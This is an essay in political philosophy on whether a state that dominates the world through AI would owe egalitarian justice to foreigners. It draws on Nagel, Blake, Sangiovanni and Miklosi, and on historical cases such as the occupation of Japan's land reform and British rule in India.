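# Whether a state that dominates the world through AI would owe justice to all humanity

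## The question and the terms it needs

Global justice is the branch of political philosophy concerned with what people owe one another across borders. Most writers in the field agree that the rich should help people who are starving. They disagree about whether it is unjust that someone born in a poor country can expect a much worse life than someone born in a rich one, even if neither goes hungry. The modern debate goes back to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and its participants have mostly assumed a world of many separate states. Artificial intelligence calls that assumption into question, because one state's AI systems might come to organize people's lives everywhere. *AI and Political Theory* (2026) surveys a young literature on what existing theories of justice imply for a world with AI. The narrower question here is whether a state that dominated the world through AI would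 owe foreigners the equality it owes its own citizens.

Suppose a farmer in Malawi grows maize and groundnuts on a small plot, and a foreign state controls the AI used by her bank, her clinic and the police. The bank uses it to decide on loans, the clinic to decide who sees the nurse first, and the police to choose whom to stop. A bad score can leave her without fertiliser for the season or in a cell for the night, and nobody she has ever voted for can change it. If the harvest fails and she cannot feed her children, the foreign state could easily help, and nearly everyone would say it should. If the harvest is good, she eats and her children go to school, but a farmer in the foreign state with the same repayment record borrows at a quarter of her interest rate and can expect to live twelve years longer. Does the foreign state owe her anything in that case?

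A small part of this picture already exists in Malawi, which has about 3.4 million smallholder farmers, according to Nation Online's *AI bridges extension gap* (2026). Only around 13 percent of the country's farmers regularly hear from a trained government adviser, according to figures in the development magazine D+C. An app called Ulangizi helps to fill the gap. Farmers reach it through WhatsApp, and it runs largely on American technology, including AI such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Azure cloud. But the Malawian government helped fund the app, and its answers follow the agriculture ministry's guidance, as Gondwe reported in *How AI is helping some small-scale farmers weather a changing climate* (2025). Ulangizi does not lend money or make arrests, and the farmer with the foreign credit score remains a thought experiment.

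### Aid and equality

Her two harvests raise two different duties. A humanitarian duty is to relieve severe need, and it ends when the need does. Duties of egalitarian justice concern how people's shares of wealth, opportunity and standing compare, beyond a guaranteed minimum. Thomas Nagel draws this distinction in *El problema de la justicia global* (2015), the Spanish version of an article he published in English in 2005. In his account, humanitarian duties depend on how badly off someone is in absolute terms, while justice concerns how groups stand relative to one another and what causes the gaps.

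Suppose 10 units a year buy a minimally decent life, with enough food, a clinic and a school. Each citizen of the AI state has 100 and each Malawian has 12. Nobody is below 10, so there is no humanitarian duty. AI then makes the citizens of the rich state ten times richer and gives each Malawian one more unit, so they have 1,000 and 13. Everyone has gained and there is still no humanitarian duty, but the ratio has grown from about 8 to 1 to about 77 to 1. Anyone who objects to that result has to appeal to egalitarian justice, or to some other claim that does not rest on need.

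Equality in this sense need not mean identical shares. Rawls's difference principle says that inequalities are just only if they most benefit the worst off. Imagine three ways of running the AI economy:

| Arrangement | Each citizen of the AI state | Each Malawian |
|---|---|---|
| Gains stay at home | 1,000 | 13 |
| Gains spread abroad | 600 | 40 |
| Equal incomes, with far less produced | 30 | 30 |

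All three options keep everyone above the minimum. If the difference principle applied to the two populations together, it would favour spreading the gains, because the worst off would then have 40, more than under either alternative. The remaining gap of 15 to 1 would be just under that principle.

Rawls would not have made this comparison. He applied the difference principle only within a state, and there only to the basic structure, his term for the main institutions that together shape people's prospects in life. Between countries he proposed a duty to assist societies too poor or too badly organised to sustain decent institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) points out that the difference principle applies for as long as the society lasts, while the duty of assistance has a target and a cutoff point, after which some peoples may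 be very rich and others quite poor without injustice. Arguments about technology can have a similar cutoff. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) defend everyone's claim to benefit from advanced AI, but concede that the part of their case resting on human rights is "capped", because it seems to stop applying once people's underlying needs are met.

The real world is harsher than the invented one, with one person in ten living on the equivalent of less than $3 a day, according to the World Bank figures that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite. Nagel grants that when poverty is this severe, justice may be a side issue, and he calls his own question morally less urgent, though philosophically harder. He also holds that everyone must respect certain rights of every other person, including bodily integrity and freedom of speech and religion. If the police beat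 the farmer because an AI system flagged her opinions, they wrong her, whoever owns the system and whether or not justice also requires equality. The dispute is about what justice requires beyond these rights.

### Ruling people and merely overpowering them

How far a foreign state's duties to a person extend may depend on what kind of power it has over her. A sovereign is a body that makes and enforces final rules for a population and claims the right to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives the word's core meaning as "supreme authority within a territory". A hegemon is a state strong enough to shape what all others can do, whether or not it claims to rule them. The United States has enormous influence over the Canadian economy, but Canadian law governs a Canadian's contracts and property. The United States has no general jurisdiction over her, and she does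 not vote in its elections.

Empire involves more control than hegemony. The political scientist Michael Doyle defines it as effective political control that one society, the metropole, imposes on another, the periphery, according to Columbia Law School's summary of his work (2025). That control covers internal as well as foreign policy. Doyle also distinguishes empire from dependence. According to the reading notes on his book at adambrown.info, a dependent country faces consequences for going its own way, whereas an empire also successfully uses force to overcome resistance. The categories overlap in practice. Nineteenth-century Britain, for example, was a hegemon in much of the world and a sovereign in its colonies.

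One element of sovereignty is a claim of authority, which is a ruler's demand that people accept its rules as binding, apart from any threat of force. A robber and a tax collector can both take your money by threat, but the tax collector also claims that you ought to pay, even if you could get away with not paying. Such a claim can be false. Usurpers make it, and Nagel thinks a colonial government can make it too.

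Human rulers have a practical reason to claim a right to be obeyed. No police force can watch everyone, so a government needs most people to obey most laws unwatched, and they are more likely to do so if they think they should. AI could weaken that reason. A system that freezes a bank account works equally well if the account's owner believes the state has no right to her obedience. A state with enough such systems might control a population closely without seeking its acceptance.

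### Three forms of AI hegemon

"Dominating the world through AI" could describe several arrangements, and the farmer's position differs in each.

In the mildest case, the hegemon is a dominant supplier. Other states keep their own laws but depend on its AI, and it can cut them off. In Malawi, for example, parliament still writes the banking rules, and the health ministry decides which clinic patients are seen first. A farmer who thinks her credit score is unfair can complain to officials in Lilongwe. But those officials cannot keep the AI service running if the foreign state withdraws it.

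A rule-setter over states goes further and dictates terms to other governments, which enforce them on their own people. It might tell Malawi to adopt a particular scoring formula and police watchlist or lose access to the AI that its banks and clinics run on. A Malawian officer still makes the arrest under a Malawian statute. Officials in Lilongwe can hear the farmer's complaint, but they can no longer act on it without risking the country's access to the AI.

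The third possibility is a direct ruler, whose AI systems apply and enforce rules on individuals everywhere. The system refuses the loan, allocates the hospital bed and orders the arrest without going through a Malawian official. If the hegemon also claims a right to the farmer's obedience, and no other body can overrule it, it is her sovereign by the definition above, whatever her citizenship. Without that claim to authority, it still has a sovereign's power over her.

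One state could hold several of these positions at once, for example by supplying an ally while dictating to a weaker neighbour. It could also move between them gradually. A supplier that attaches conditions to its service has begun to set rules, and there is no sharp line between a condition of sale and an order.

### Two answers

Philosophers who disagree about the farmer's second harvest usually disagree about the ground of justice, which is the fact that makes people owe one another egalitarian justice. That fact may be about a relationship between people or about persons as such.

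On the political conception, that fact is a shared sovereign. People owe egalitarian justice only to those who are, as Miklosi puts it in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, "subject to the authority of the same political institutions". Nagel's reason is that a state forces its members to obey and also acts in their name. Outsiders keep their basic rights and their claim to humanitarian help. Nagel holds that nobody has a duty to create a shared state with them, just as nobody has a duty to marry and have children, though those who do so take on the obligations. In *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, his critics Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel reduce the view to the thesis that there is no justice outside the state. But Nagel says that full justice does not apply to the world as a whole unless a unified sovereign power comes to govern it. This condition matters for AI because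 a hegemon that became such a power would owe the farmer what it owes its citizens, even if it had never meant to take on that obligation.

Cosmopolitanism is the view that people owe egalitarian justice, in principle, to every human being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* (2015) explains that cosmopolitans think each person is entitled to equal consideration whatever her nationality. Being born in Malawi is as much a matter of luck as being born to poor parents, and the philosopher Thomas Pogge calls nationality "just one further deep contingency", alongside race and social class. On this view, separate states are at best useful tools for delivering justice and at worst obstacles to it. For a cosmopolitan of this kind, the farmer had a claim to equality before any AI system scored her. A hegemon changes what can be done about that claim, because a state able to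 reach everyone can no longer claim that global justice is impracticable. Some cosmopolitans base their argument less on shared humanity than on the institutions of world trade, which they regard as a basic structure that already spans the globe.

Nagel finds the choice hard but thinks the political conception is probably correct. He supposes that most people in rich countries accept it and remarks that it is very convenient for them, which does not make it false. Philosophers may instead favor cosmopolitanism. The class notes in Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018) call it "the one to beat".

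### Taking statehood apart

An ordinary state makes law, enforces it on individuals, demands that they accept it, acts in their name and usually lets them vote. Because these features occur together, it is hard to tell which of them makes citizens owe one another equality. Real and imagined cases with only some of the features can help. If a colonial government owed its subjects equality although they had no vote, then the vote cannot be what creates the duty. If border guards can use force on a foreigner without owing her equality, then force alone does not create it either. The table lists eight cases and the form of AI hegemon to which each is relevant.

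| Case | What it shares with statehood | What it lacks | Form it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary state | Law, force, a claim of authority, citizenship | Nothing | Direct ruler |
| Colonies and occupied countries | Law, force, a claim of authority | Equal citizenship | Direct ruler |
| Immigration control | Force against individuals | On Nagel's account, any demand that outsiders accept the rules | Direct ruler by force alone |
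| The World Trade Organization | Rules that states can hardly refuse | Its own police and courts for individuals | Rule-setter over states |
| The United States since 1945 | Power over what other states can do | A general claim to rule them | Dominant supplier, rule-setter over states |
| Foreign reliance on American AI | Control of a service others need | Lawmaking for the people who use it | Dominant supplier |
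| Claims to a share in AI's gains | Nothing that the claims depend on | Rule of any kind | All three, since the claims do not rest on rule |
| A state governing the whole world through AI | Final rules and the force to apply them | Possibly citizenship, possibly the claim of authority | Direct ruler |

The comparison is less rigorous than an experiment, because colonies differed from ordinary states in more than citizenship, and people who already favour one answer tend to read the cases as supporting it. It also tests the political conception more severely than it tests cosmopolitanism. The political conception depends on a shared sovereign making the difference its defenders say it does. A cosmopolitan who thinks that being human is enough for a claim to equality expects the farmer to have that claim in all eight cases, so rearranging the features of statehood cannot show the cosmopolitan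 to be wrong.

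## The sovereign state: why fellow citizens are said to owe one another equality

In most countries taxes on the rich help to pay for poor children's schools, and few people regard this as charity. Nagel agrees that it is a matter of justice. He then has to explain why the same taxpayers owe a poor child in Malawi so much less, when neither child chose where or to whom she was born. He does not number the steps of his answer, but they come to this:

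1. Just institutions need large numbers of people to keep to the same rules for a long time, and only a sovereign can assure each of them that the others will.
2. Different kinds of relationship call for different principles, so a principle for a state's laws need not apply to friendships, firms or dealings between countries.
3. A state forces its members to obey, and it also acts in their name and expects them to accept its authority.
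4. Whoever makes this demand on people owes them a justification for the system they have to uphold.
5. The system lacks that justification if it gives some members worse prospects than others for arbitrary reasons, such as race, sex or their parents' wealth, and has no further defence for doing so.
6. Nobody makes this demand on people outside the state.

It follows that members of a state owe one another egalitarian justice, and owe outsiders only what every human being owes every other.

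### What Hobbes and Rawls contribute

The first premise comes from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. He thought people without a government could work out what justice requires but could not practise it. Suppose a thousand families want a school, and each will pay a tenth of its income if the others do. A family that pays while the rest hold back loses the money and gets no school. Hobbes assumed that people were self-interested, but Nagel thinks fair-minded families would have much the same problem. They would still have to agree on whether a tenth is the right share and whether a family with six children pays less, and a few refusals could make the scheme fail. A central authority sets the terms and penalises refusal, so each family can pay without fear of wasting its money.

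This premise supports the political conception less than it seems to. A cosmopolitan can agree that only a sovereign could deliver equality to everyone, and Nagel says that on both views global justice would require global sovereignty. *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion* (Abizadeh 2007) distinguishes two of the senses in which justice may "require" an institution. If the institution is an existence condition, no demands of justice arise until it exists, just as a bachelor has no husband's duties to neglect. If it is an instrumental condition, the demands already exist, and one of them is to build the institution, just as a town without a fire brigade ought to get one for fire safety. Hobbes's point about assurance shows only that the state is an instrumental condition of justice. Nagel needs it to be closer to an existence condition, and premises 3 to 5 have to show that it is.

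The second premise is Rawls's. He rejected what the philosopher Liam Murphy calls monism, the idea that the same basic principles must govern both institutions and personal conduct. Rawls's best-known use of the point is against utilitarianism, which tells us to produce the greatest total benefit. A woman may sensibly accept a painful operation now for twenty healthy years later, but a government that inflicts the pain on her so that somebody else can have those years is doing something quite different, even if the totals match. Rawls also applied the difference principle to tax law without expecting parents to use it when they divide their time between their own children and the neighbours'. So one principle can apply to citizens and another to foreigners without contradiction. Nagel accepts that avoiding contradiction is not enough, and he still has to explain why citizens owe one another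 equality.

### Subject and author

He answers that a citizen is both subject to laws she did not choose and one of the people in whose name the state makes them. Abizadeh quotes Nagel's description of citizens as "putative joint authors of the coercively imposed system". They are only putative authors because hardly any of them wrote the tax code and most never agreed to belong, but the state treats them as authors anyway. If it has to pay compensation for a wrong, they contribute whether or not they took part. It also claims authority over them, so a citizen who votes against a tax and loses is still supposed to regard the tax as binding.

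Two girls are born in the same city, one to a surgeon and one to a cleaner. The laws on inheritance and school funding give the surgeon's daughter far better prospects. The cleaner's daughter will spend her life obeying those laws, helping to pay for their enforcement and sharing responsibility for them as a citizen. Nagel thinks this entitles her to ask why she should accept them, and her mother's job is not an adequate answer. If the state has no better reason to give her, it is getting her cooperation by force alone. In a passage that Miklosi quotes, Nagel objects to our being "fellow participants in a collective enterprise" that generates such inequalities through laws it imposes by force.

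Her complaint is about the legal framework, not everything people do within it. A baker who takes a rival's customers owes him no equal concern, but the laws of contract, tax and bankruptcy under which the rival closes his shop have to be defensible to both of them. Nagel's list of what members can claim through their institutions includes democracy, equal citizenship, freedom from discrimination, equal opportunity and public policies that correct unfair distribution. He also points out that people cannot opt out of their society's rules unless they emigrate. Because membership is not voluntary, a society's institutions have to offer people better terms than a club would.

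Nagel acknowledges that it is odd for membership of a state to determine who may complain about arbitrary inequalities, when membership is itself as arbitrary as anything else about a person's birth. He thinks the demand for equality comes from how the system affects the people inside it, however they got there.

A second oddity arises in states that give their people no say. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), a set of course notes, records the worry that subjects of a monarchy would have a weaker claim to equality than voters, because they are less responsible for the rules. That would be perverse, but Nagel can avoid it by reading authorship loosely, as he does when he extends his account to colonial governments. A ruler who claims authority over people and expects their support then counts as acting in their name, even without elections. This preserves the subjects'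 claim to equality, but authorship then means little more than the ruler's claim to authority.

The fifth step most needs defence. The king could tell the cleaner's daughter that without his laws she would be living in chaos, which is a good reason to accept them but has nothing to do with equality. To reach a conclusion about equality, Nagel has to compare the king's laws with others he could have made. If a different inheritance law would give her a fairer start and keep the peace equally well, the danger of chaos does not justify the present one. That seems the right comparison for someone who must live under the laws permanently, but the fact that the king owes her a justification does not by itself establish that it is.

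### When a hegemon would owe equality

Nagel holds that full justice worldwide depends on a unified sovereign, and he allows that one may arise through historical developments that justice did not require. A state that came to govern the world would therefore owe its new subjects the same justice whether it gained power by selling better software or by conquest.

A hegemon could owe some people equality without governing everyone. The rule is that we must give equal status to anyone who belongs with us to a strong political community that imposes its rules by force, and world government is the extreme case, in which this covers everyone. If the AI state ruled Malawi directly and left Brazil alone, it would owe equality to Malawians but not to Brazilians. In the invented figures used earlier, Malawians had 13 units each when the gains from AI stayed at home and 40 when the AI state spread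 them abroad. The AI state could leave them at 13 without injustice if it were a foreign power, but not if it were their sovereign and held its own economy to the difference principle.

The dominant supplier does not meet the condition, because Malawi's parliament still governs Malawi. On a straightforward reading, the rule-setter over states does not meet it either. Nagel thinks that rules which reach people only through their own governments do not create the relationship he has in mind, and he applies this view to trade bodies. The farmer's claim to equality would then depend on whether a Malawian officer or the hegemon's own system ordered her arrest. That is a small difference on which to base so large a duty, particularly if the officer had no choice.

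Nagel also thinks that people have no duty to form a shared state with outsiders and may actively try to avoid one. A hegemon that can get what it wants as a supplier therefore has a reason not to govern other countries, since governing Malawi would cost it 27 units a head in the example above. Nagel sees a similar temptation in the real world, where rich countries want stronger international institutions to deal with trade and the climate but not the obligations to foreigners that might come with them. A state that keeps its distance must still respect basic rights and relieve desperate need, and Nagel adds that it commits a lesser injustice of its own if it props up an unjust regime.

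In the master's thesis *Coercion, Responsibility and the Scope of Justice*, Mráz (2010) argues that Nagel cannot consistently deny a duty to create a world state. Nagel follows Hobbes and Kant in holding that people must leave the state of nature, the condition of having no common government, because their basic rights are not safe there. But states have no common government either. If insecurity obliges individuals to form a state, Mráz argues, it also gives us reason to establish a global authority, and egalitarian justice would then follow by Nagel's own conditional rule.

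Nagel answers that people can secure their basic rights more or less locally, with whatever community is willing to join them, and that their duty to create a state ends once they have a reasonably safe one. This is plausible for a country that can protect its own people, but less so for one whose clinics and police a foreign company or government could shut down overnight. Mráz's argument therefore becomes stronger as a country grows more dependent on a foreign supplier.

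Nagel thinks justice does not require a world sovereign, but he ends by guessing how one might arise. He observes that, historically, someone has usually concentrated power first, and the people under it have then demanded a voice and a fairer share. The founders of the United States protected slavery because otherwise not all thirteen former colonies would have joined. Lincoln later fought to preserve the Union, knowing that progress towards justice required central power over the territory. Nagel expects global justice, if it comes, to develop from global structures of power that are plainly unjust but that the strongest states can tolerate. An AI hegemon could be such a structure. But this pattern depends on rulers having to give way to reformers or fear a revolution, and a ruler with AI police may not have to do either.

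### Blake's argument from autonomy

Four years before Nagel's article, Blake (2001) reached a similar conclusion in *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy* without appealing to joint authorship. He starts from autonomy, meaning people's control over their own lives. Coercion removes options and subjects one person to the will of another, so it is wrong unless justified. But people also need coercion to be autonomous. Without courts and settled property law, nobody could plan a career or save for old age.

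The state cannot stop coercing people, so it has to justify itself to each of them on terms they could not reasonably reject. Its laws on property, contract and tax largely determine who ends up with what. A cleaner who ends up among the worst off can reasonably object if other laws would have left the worst off better off. The state must therefore choose laws that leave the worst off as well off as possible, which is roughly what the difference principle demands. Blake argues that foreigners do not live under comparable coercion, so a state does not owe them this justification. In his later book, *Justice and Foreign Policy*, he adds that a state does owe foreigners help towards a minimally autonomous life.

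The two theories could disagree about an AI hegemon. Suppose it governs the farmer directly, freezing her account and ordering her arrest when she breaks its rules, but never claims that she ought to obey. Nagel's account has difficulty explaining why she would have a claim to equality, because nobody is asking her to accept anything. Blake's account gives her that claim because the hegemon coerces her as thoroughly as any state coerces its citizens.

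### Can coercion carry the weight?

Sangiovanni (2016), in *Is Coercion a Ground of Distributive Justice?*, doubts that coercion gives rise to duties of equality. He imagines a just state in which a terrorist attack disables the police and the army for several years. Crime goes up, but most people keep obeying the law out of solidarity and know that others do too. Parliament still meets and taxes still come in. A group of rich citizens then announces that they no longer have to pay the high taxes that kept shares equal, because nobody is coercing anybody. Sangiovanni thinks they are obviously wrong, and if they are, people can owe one another equality without coercion.

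Blake objects that such a society is very unlikely, but that doesn't matter in a thought experiment. His better reply is that anyone who breaks the law still risks losing its protection. Sangiovanni removes that threat too, by supposing everyone knows that people who stop paying will keep all their rights and suffer no penalty. Even then, the rich group's argument looks no better. Nagel can handle this version more easily than Blake can, because the state in the example still makes laws in its citizens' name and expects them to comply.

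One response is to treat coercion as one of several sources of egalitarian duties, so that a society without coercion may have such duties for another reason. The manuscript *A Brief for Pluralism* defends a view of this kind, on which a cosmopolitan account based on coercion need not make coercion a necessary condition. This is a good defence of coercion's relevance, but it helps Blake little because, as Sangiovanni points out, if coercion is merely sufficient, Blake can no longer rule out that something else creates egalitarian duties across borders.

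Blake's definition of coercion raises a further difficulty. Suppose a rich state says it will keep trading with a poorer one only if it can use the poorer state's military bases. For Blake, this is coercion if the proposal leaves the poorer state worse off than it morally ought to be, which here means if the rich state already owed it the trade. A hegemon's threat to withdraw clinic software from Malawi would likewise be coercive only if the hegemon had a prior duty to supply it. Within a state, a fair tax with proportionate penalties would coerce nobody by this test, because it leaves nobody worse off than she ought to be. Sangiovanni draws the absurd consequence that every state except the most just ones would have to pursue equality. The test is also circular, because we would need to know people's fair shares before we could tell whether a tax coerced them.

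Blake answers that much of the law, such as traffic and property law, forbids things that were not wrong beforehand, and so takes away freedoms people had. But he also holds that people have a duty to set up such laws, and Sangiovanni replies that, if so, they had no right to be free of them. Blake could drop the moral test and call every enforced threat coercive. That would restore his domestic argument, but a great deal of international pressure would then count as coercive too.

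The strongest objection concerns whose interests can justify coercion. Suppose I threaten to break your arm unless you hand over your car. The threat is unjustified if I want the car so that your son can drive to a party, but justified if I need it to rescue ten people from drowning. The ten lives justify the threat even though nobody is coercing those people, and their lives would matter just as much if you had given me the keys willingly. I need a good reason to coerce you, but that reason does not have to be about you.

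The same holds for taxes. Suppose a state can use a tax either to raise its poorest citizen from 20 units to 22 or to raise a Malawian from 13 to 20. Coercion explains why the state must justify the tax to the people who pay it, but not why the citizen's 2 units would justify it better than the Malawian's 7. Blake might reply that the state has to justify its whole scheme to the poorest citizen, and that telling her the money did more good abroad uses her for other people's benefit. But you also lose your car for other people's benefit, and you have no complaint if the ten are drowning. To favour the citizen, Blake must assume she already had a special claim on the money, which is what the appeal to coercion was supposed to prove. Sangiovanni concludes that coercion is redundant, and in other work he looks for the source of egalitarian duties in reciprocity.

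He also notes that a theory concerned with everyone's autonomy could support much more than a minimum worldwide, because poverty and bad schools limit people's control over their lives just as police do. Sangiovanni does not endorse this position. *Coercion, Justification, and Inequality* (2015), a reply to Blake's book, combines the same commitment to autonomy with the view that egalitarian principles apply globally.

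### Must someone be responsible for an injustice?

Miklosi suggests an explanation, which Nagel does not spell out, for why acting in people's name should matter so much. On this reconstruction, an inequality can be unjust only if some agent is responsible for it. Many inequalities have no such agent. If the young people of a region all move to the city for better pay, those who stay behind may end up with closed shops and worse schools, though no single mover did anything wrong. Someone can be responsible for the overall result only if all these people together form a collective agent.

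For an account of collective agents Miklosi turns to the philosopher Philip Pettit. A group is an agent, in Pettit's view, if it can make consistent decisions over time and carry them out. Counting votes on each question separately will not achieve this. Imagine three ministers who agree to raise taxes only if the budget is short and borrowing is impossible:

| | Is the budget short? | Is borrowing impossible? | Raise taxes? |
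|---|---|---|---|
| First minister | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second minister | Yes | No | No |
| Third minister | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each minister is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The cabinet needs a procedure to settle the matter, and its decision will then be more than a tally of its members' opinions. The cabinet can also be responsible for something that no individual minister is responsible for. States have central procedures of this kind and the power to enforce their decisions, but humanity as a whole has neither.

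In the last step of Miklosi's reconstruction, a state's responsibility passes to its members if it acts in their name, and the state owes a justification for the resulting inequalities only to people who share that responsibility. On this view, if the gap between Malawi and a rich country arose from millions of trades that were each innocent, it is not an injustice that anyone committed.

Miklosi then attacks the view he has strengthened. His first objection is a dilemma about whether arbitrary inequality is bad in itself. If it is not, a state does nothing wrong by being responsible for it, and citizens have no complaint. Similarly, nobody can blame me for being responsible for an even number of books on a shelf, because there is nothing wrong with an even number. If arbitrary inequality is bad in itself, it is also bad between countries, and the absence of a responsible agent is a reason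 to create one. Miklosi points out that Nagel already reasons this way about basic rights, since Nagel thinks people without a government must form one to protect those rights.

The best reply is that the wrong lies in one agent treating people unequally, not in the gap between them. Suppose two pupils at different schools write equally good essays, and the first pupil's teacher gives an A while the second's gives a B. The second pupil may be unlucky, but neither teacher has treated her worse than a classmate. If the same teacher had given both marks, the second pupil would have a complaint, even though the gap between the marks would be the same, because teachers owe equal treatment to the pupils they mark. Nagel similarly makes the requirement of equality conditional on belonging to the same political community. This gets him out of the dilemma, but responsibility for outcomes then no longer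 explains why citizens owe one another equality. The explanation has to come directly from the relationship between them, which returns us to the gap in the fifth premise.

In his second objection, Miklosi grants the reconstruction and argues that it leads to global justice anyway. Each state claims a right to control its territory, other states recognise that right, and governments expect people everywhere to respect it. Nagel denies that governments ask outsiders to do more than submit to border rules, but Miklosi thinks this misdescribes what governments claim. If he is right, everyone lives under a single system of states that requires their compliance, and everyone can ask for a justification of its effects on how people fare.

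No one can be asked to justify inequality across the system of states. Nagel describes international arrangements as bargains between governments, each acting for its own people and enforcing the results through its own officials. On the reconstruction that Miklosi has granted, only a group with central decision-making can be responsible for an inequality, and the system of states has no central decision-making. Individual states may still owe outsiders some reason for keeping them out, but that reason need not involve equality. The reason could be that separate states protect basic rights well enough. This reply depends, however, on no one being in charge. If an AI hegemon dictated to every government how to run its borders, trade and property law, the system would have a central decision-maker, even if each state's own officials still enforced the rules.

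## Colonies and occupied countries: rule over people who are not citizens

Nagel built his argument around self-governing societies. The legal scholar Robert Post asked him what it implied for people whose rulers came from outside, such as the subjects of a colonial government or the Germans and Japanese under Allied occupation after the Second World War. These people could not vote out the foreign power that controlled their laws. If only people who jointly author a law can demand equality from one another, those under colonial rule or occupation would seem to have no claim to it.

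Nagel argues in a footnote that the rulers of colonies and occupied countries owe justice to the people they rule, whether or not colonial rule is unjust in itself. A government that claims political authority over people also claims to rule by more than force. It provides a system of law, expects them to uphold it as participants, and intends it to serve their interests even though they did not make it. Because the government asks them to commit to the law as well as submit to it, Nagel thinks it imposes the law in their name, in a broad sense.

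Suppose a colonial court convicts a weaver of evading the salt tax. The judge tells her that she ought to have paid, so the government owes her a reason to regard the tax, and the system it funds, as fair to her. She can ask for that reason without being a citizen or having a vote. So if Nagel is right about colonies, the duty cannot come from citizenship or the vote, although a just government may have to grant them.

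A colonial government can owe justice to its subjects without being legitimate. The weaver may think, correctly, that the judge has no right to hold court in her country. On Nagel's account, the duty comes from making the demand, so a ruler with no right to make it still takes on the duty.

Nagel's remark about serving the subjects' interests is a problem, because if the duty required good intentions, a colony run openly for profit would owe its people less than a well-meaning one would. He would do better to base the duty only on the expectation of obedience, since a government that rules for profit also expects its subjects to obey and convicts them of crimes when they don't.

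### Japan under occupation, 1945 to 1952

American planners first intended to govern Japan directly through a military administration. A draft of 11 August 1945 introduced indirect control instead, according to the National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries*. The policy statement that followed, which the library also reproduces, put the Emperor and his government under a Supreme Commander, General Douglas MacArthur. He was to work through Japanese agencies wherever he could, partly because the United States wanted to commit as few troops and resources as possible. If the Allies disagreed, American policy would prevail.

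The U.S. government claimed very wide authority for General MacArthur in occupied Japan. The State Department's *Instructions to General of the Army Douglas MacArthur (Message No. 1)* (1945) told him that relations with Japan rested on unconditional surrender, not a contract. He was not to "entertain any question on the part of the Japanese as to" the scope of his powers, and he could bypass the Japanese government and act directly. A separate directive in the National Diet Library collection said the policy was to use the existing form of government, "not to support it".

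The occupation of Japan made the demand for acceptance that Nagel has in mind, because it saved manpower by relying on people's habit of obeying Japanese law. The commander's decisions reached ordinary Japanese people as Japanese law, which Japanese officials told them to obey. This was so even though he refused to discuss his powers, and so may not look like someone who owed people a justification.

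The occupation also changed who owned Japan's farmland. Before the land reform, about 70 percent of farmers rented some or all of their land and gave the landlord 50 to 70 percent of the crop grown on it, according to *Land Reform in Japan* (Williamson 1951). MacArthur said that he wanted to "destroy the economic bondage which has enslaved the Japanese farmer" (University of Pittsburgh's history of the occupation), and he had the Japanese parliament pass the necessary laws.

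Under Japan's land reform of 1946, the state bought all the land that absentee landlords rented out. Landlords who lived locally could keep about one hectare of rented land and about three hectares of their own. *Japan's Post-war Agricultural Land Reform* reports that the state bought 1.74 million hectares and sold it to 4.75 million tenants. That averages a little over a third of a hectare each. *The Fable of Land Reform* puts the rented land in 1941 at 2.68 million hectares, so the transfers equalled about two thirds of it. *Debating the Allied Occupation of Japan* reports that tenants fell from over 73 percent of the farm population to 30 percent, and that the last transfers were in 1951.

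Landlords received very little for this land because the government had set land prices by the price level of autumn 1945, and inflation then accelerated sharply. Wholesale prices rose 55-fold between 1944 and 1948, according to Japan's Ministry of Finance.

Economists disagree about how the reform affected growth. *The Fable of Land Reform* calls it expropriation and argues that it slowed the growth of farm productivity, because investors had financed farming by renting out land. Kawagoe (1999), in *Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan*, thinks that farming recovered for other reasons, possibly better technical knowledge and the return of fertiliser. Kitamura (2018), by contrast, finds that the new owners adopted labour-saving technology, young people left for the cities, and the reform added about 12 percent of 1974 GDP over two decades.

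The dispute matters for the difference principle, because applying it means comparing how the worst off fared with how they would have fared under other rules. But a tenant who had been handing over half his crop got the land almost free, so productivity growth would have had to slow a great deal before he was worse off as an owner.

The reform is weaker evidence about what Americans thought they owed the Japanese. Williamson presents discontented tenants as easy recruits for extremists, so Washington had a selfish reason to help them. But the episode does show that a foreign ruler can transform the distribution of wealth within about five years, so such a ruler cannot easily excuse itself by saying that fairness is impractical.

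The occupation of Japan is also hard to classify as either direct rule over people or rule-setting for states. Japanese farmers received the occupation's rules through their own government, and Nagel holds that rules which reach people only that way do not create egalitarian duties. Yet he accepts that an occupying power owes justice. The best way to reconcile these views is to look at who had final authority. MacArthur could overrule or bypass the Japanese government, and the government could not withdraw from the arrangement.

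### British India

The British in India claimed much the same authority but redistributed far less. The East India Company went there to trade and gradually acquired jurisdiction over most of the subcontinent (Moore 2016, *Justice and Colonialism*). A 1773 Act of Parliament made clear that the Company exercised this sovereignty on behalf of the Crown, which ruled India directly from 1859 to 1947.

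In Bengal the Company's Permanent Settlement of 1793 recognised the zamindars, who had collected the land tax, as the owners of the land, and fixed the amount they had to pay the state. Later laws protected some cultivators against eviction and higher rents, but the zamindars kept their estates. India and Pakistan abolished the system only after independence.

On Nagel's account, the British owed a cultivator in Bengal the same justice that the Americans owed a tenant in Japan, because both governments ran courts and expected obedience. The Japanese tenant received much more of it. People sometimes defend the occupation of Japan as a legitimate response to a war that Japan had started, but few now defend British rule in India as legitimate. Nagel's answer to Post applies to both cases because it covers any ruler who claims authority, rightly or wrongly.

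The Company's history is also a warning that a supplier can become a ruler. It began by selling goods and ended up trying court cases and collecting taxes, and no single date marks the change. If Nagel is right, its duties to Indians grew as it moved from trading to governing, regardless of how its shareholders saw the business.

### Equal to whom?

Nagel's footnote does not settle whom colonial subjects should be equal to. A Japanese tenant farmer could compare himself with his landlord or with a farmer in Iowa, and the land reform narrowed only the gap with his landlord.

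If an AI hegemon has to be fair only among its foreign subjects, it could leave every Malawian at the 13 units of the earlier example. If the comparison also includes its own citizens, the difference principle requires it to raise Malawians to 40 units.

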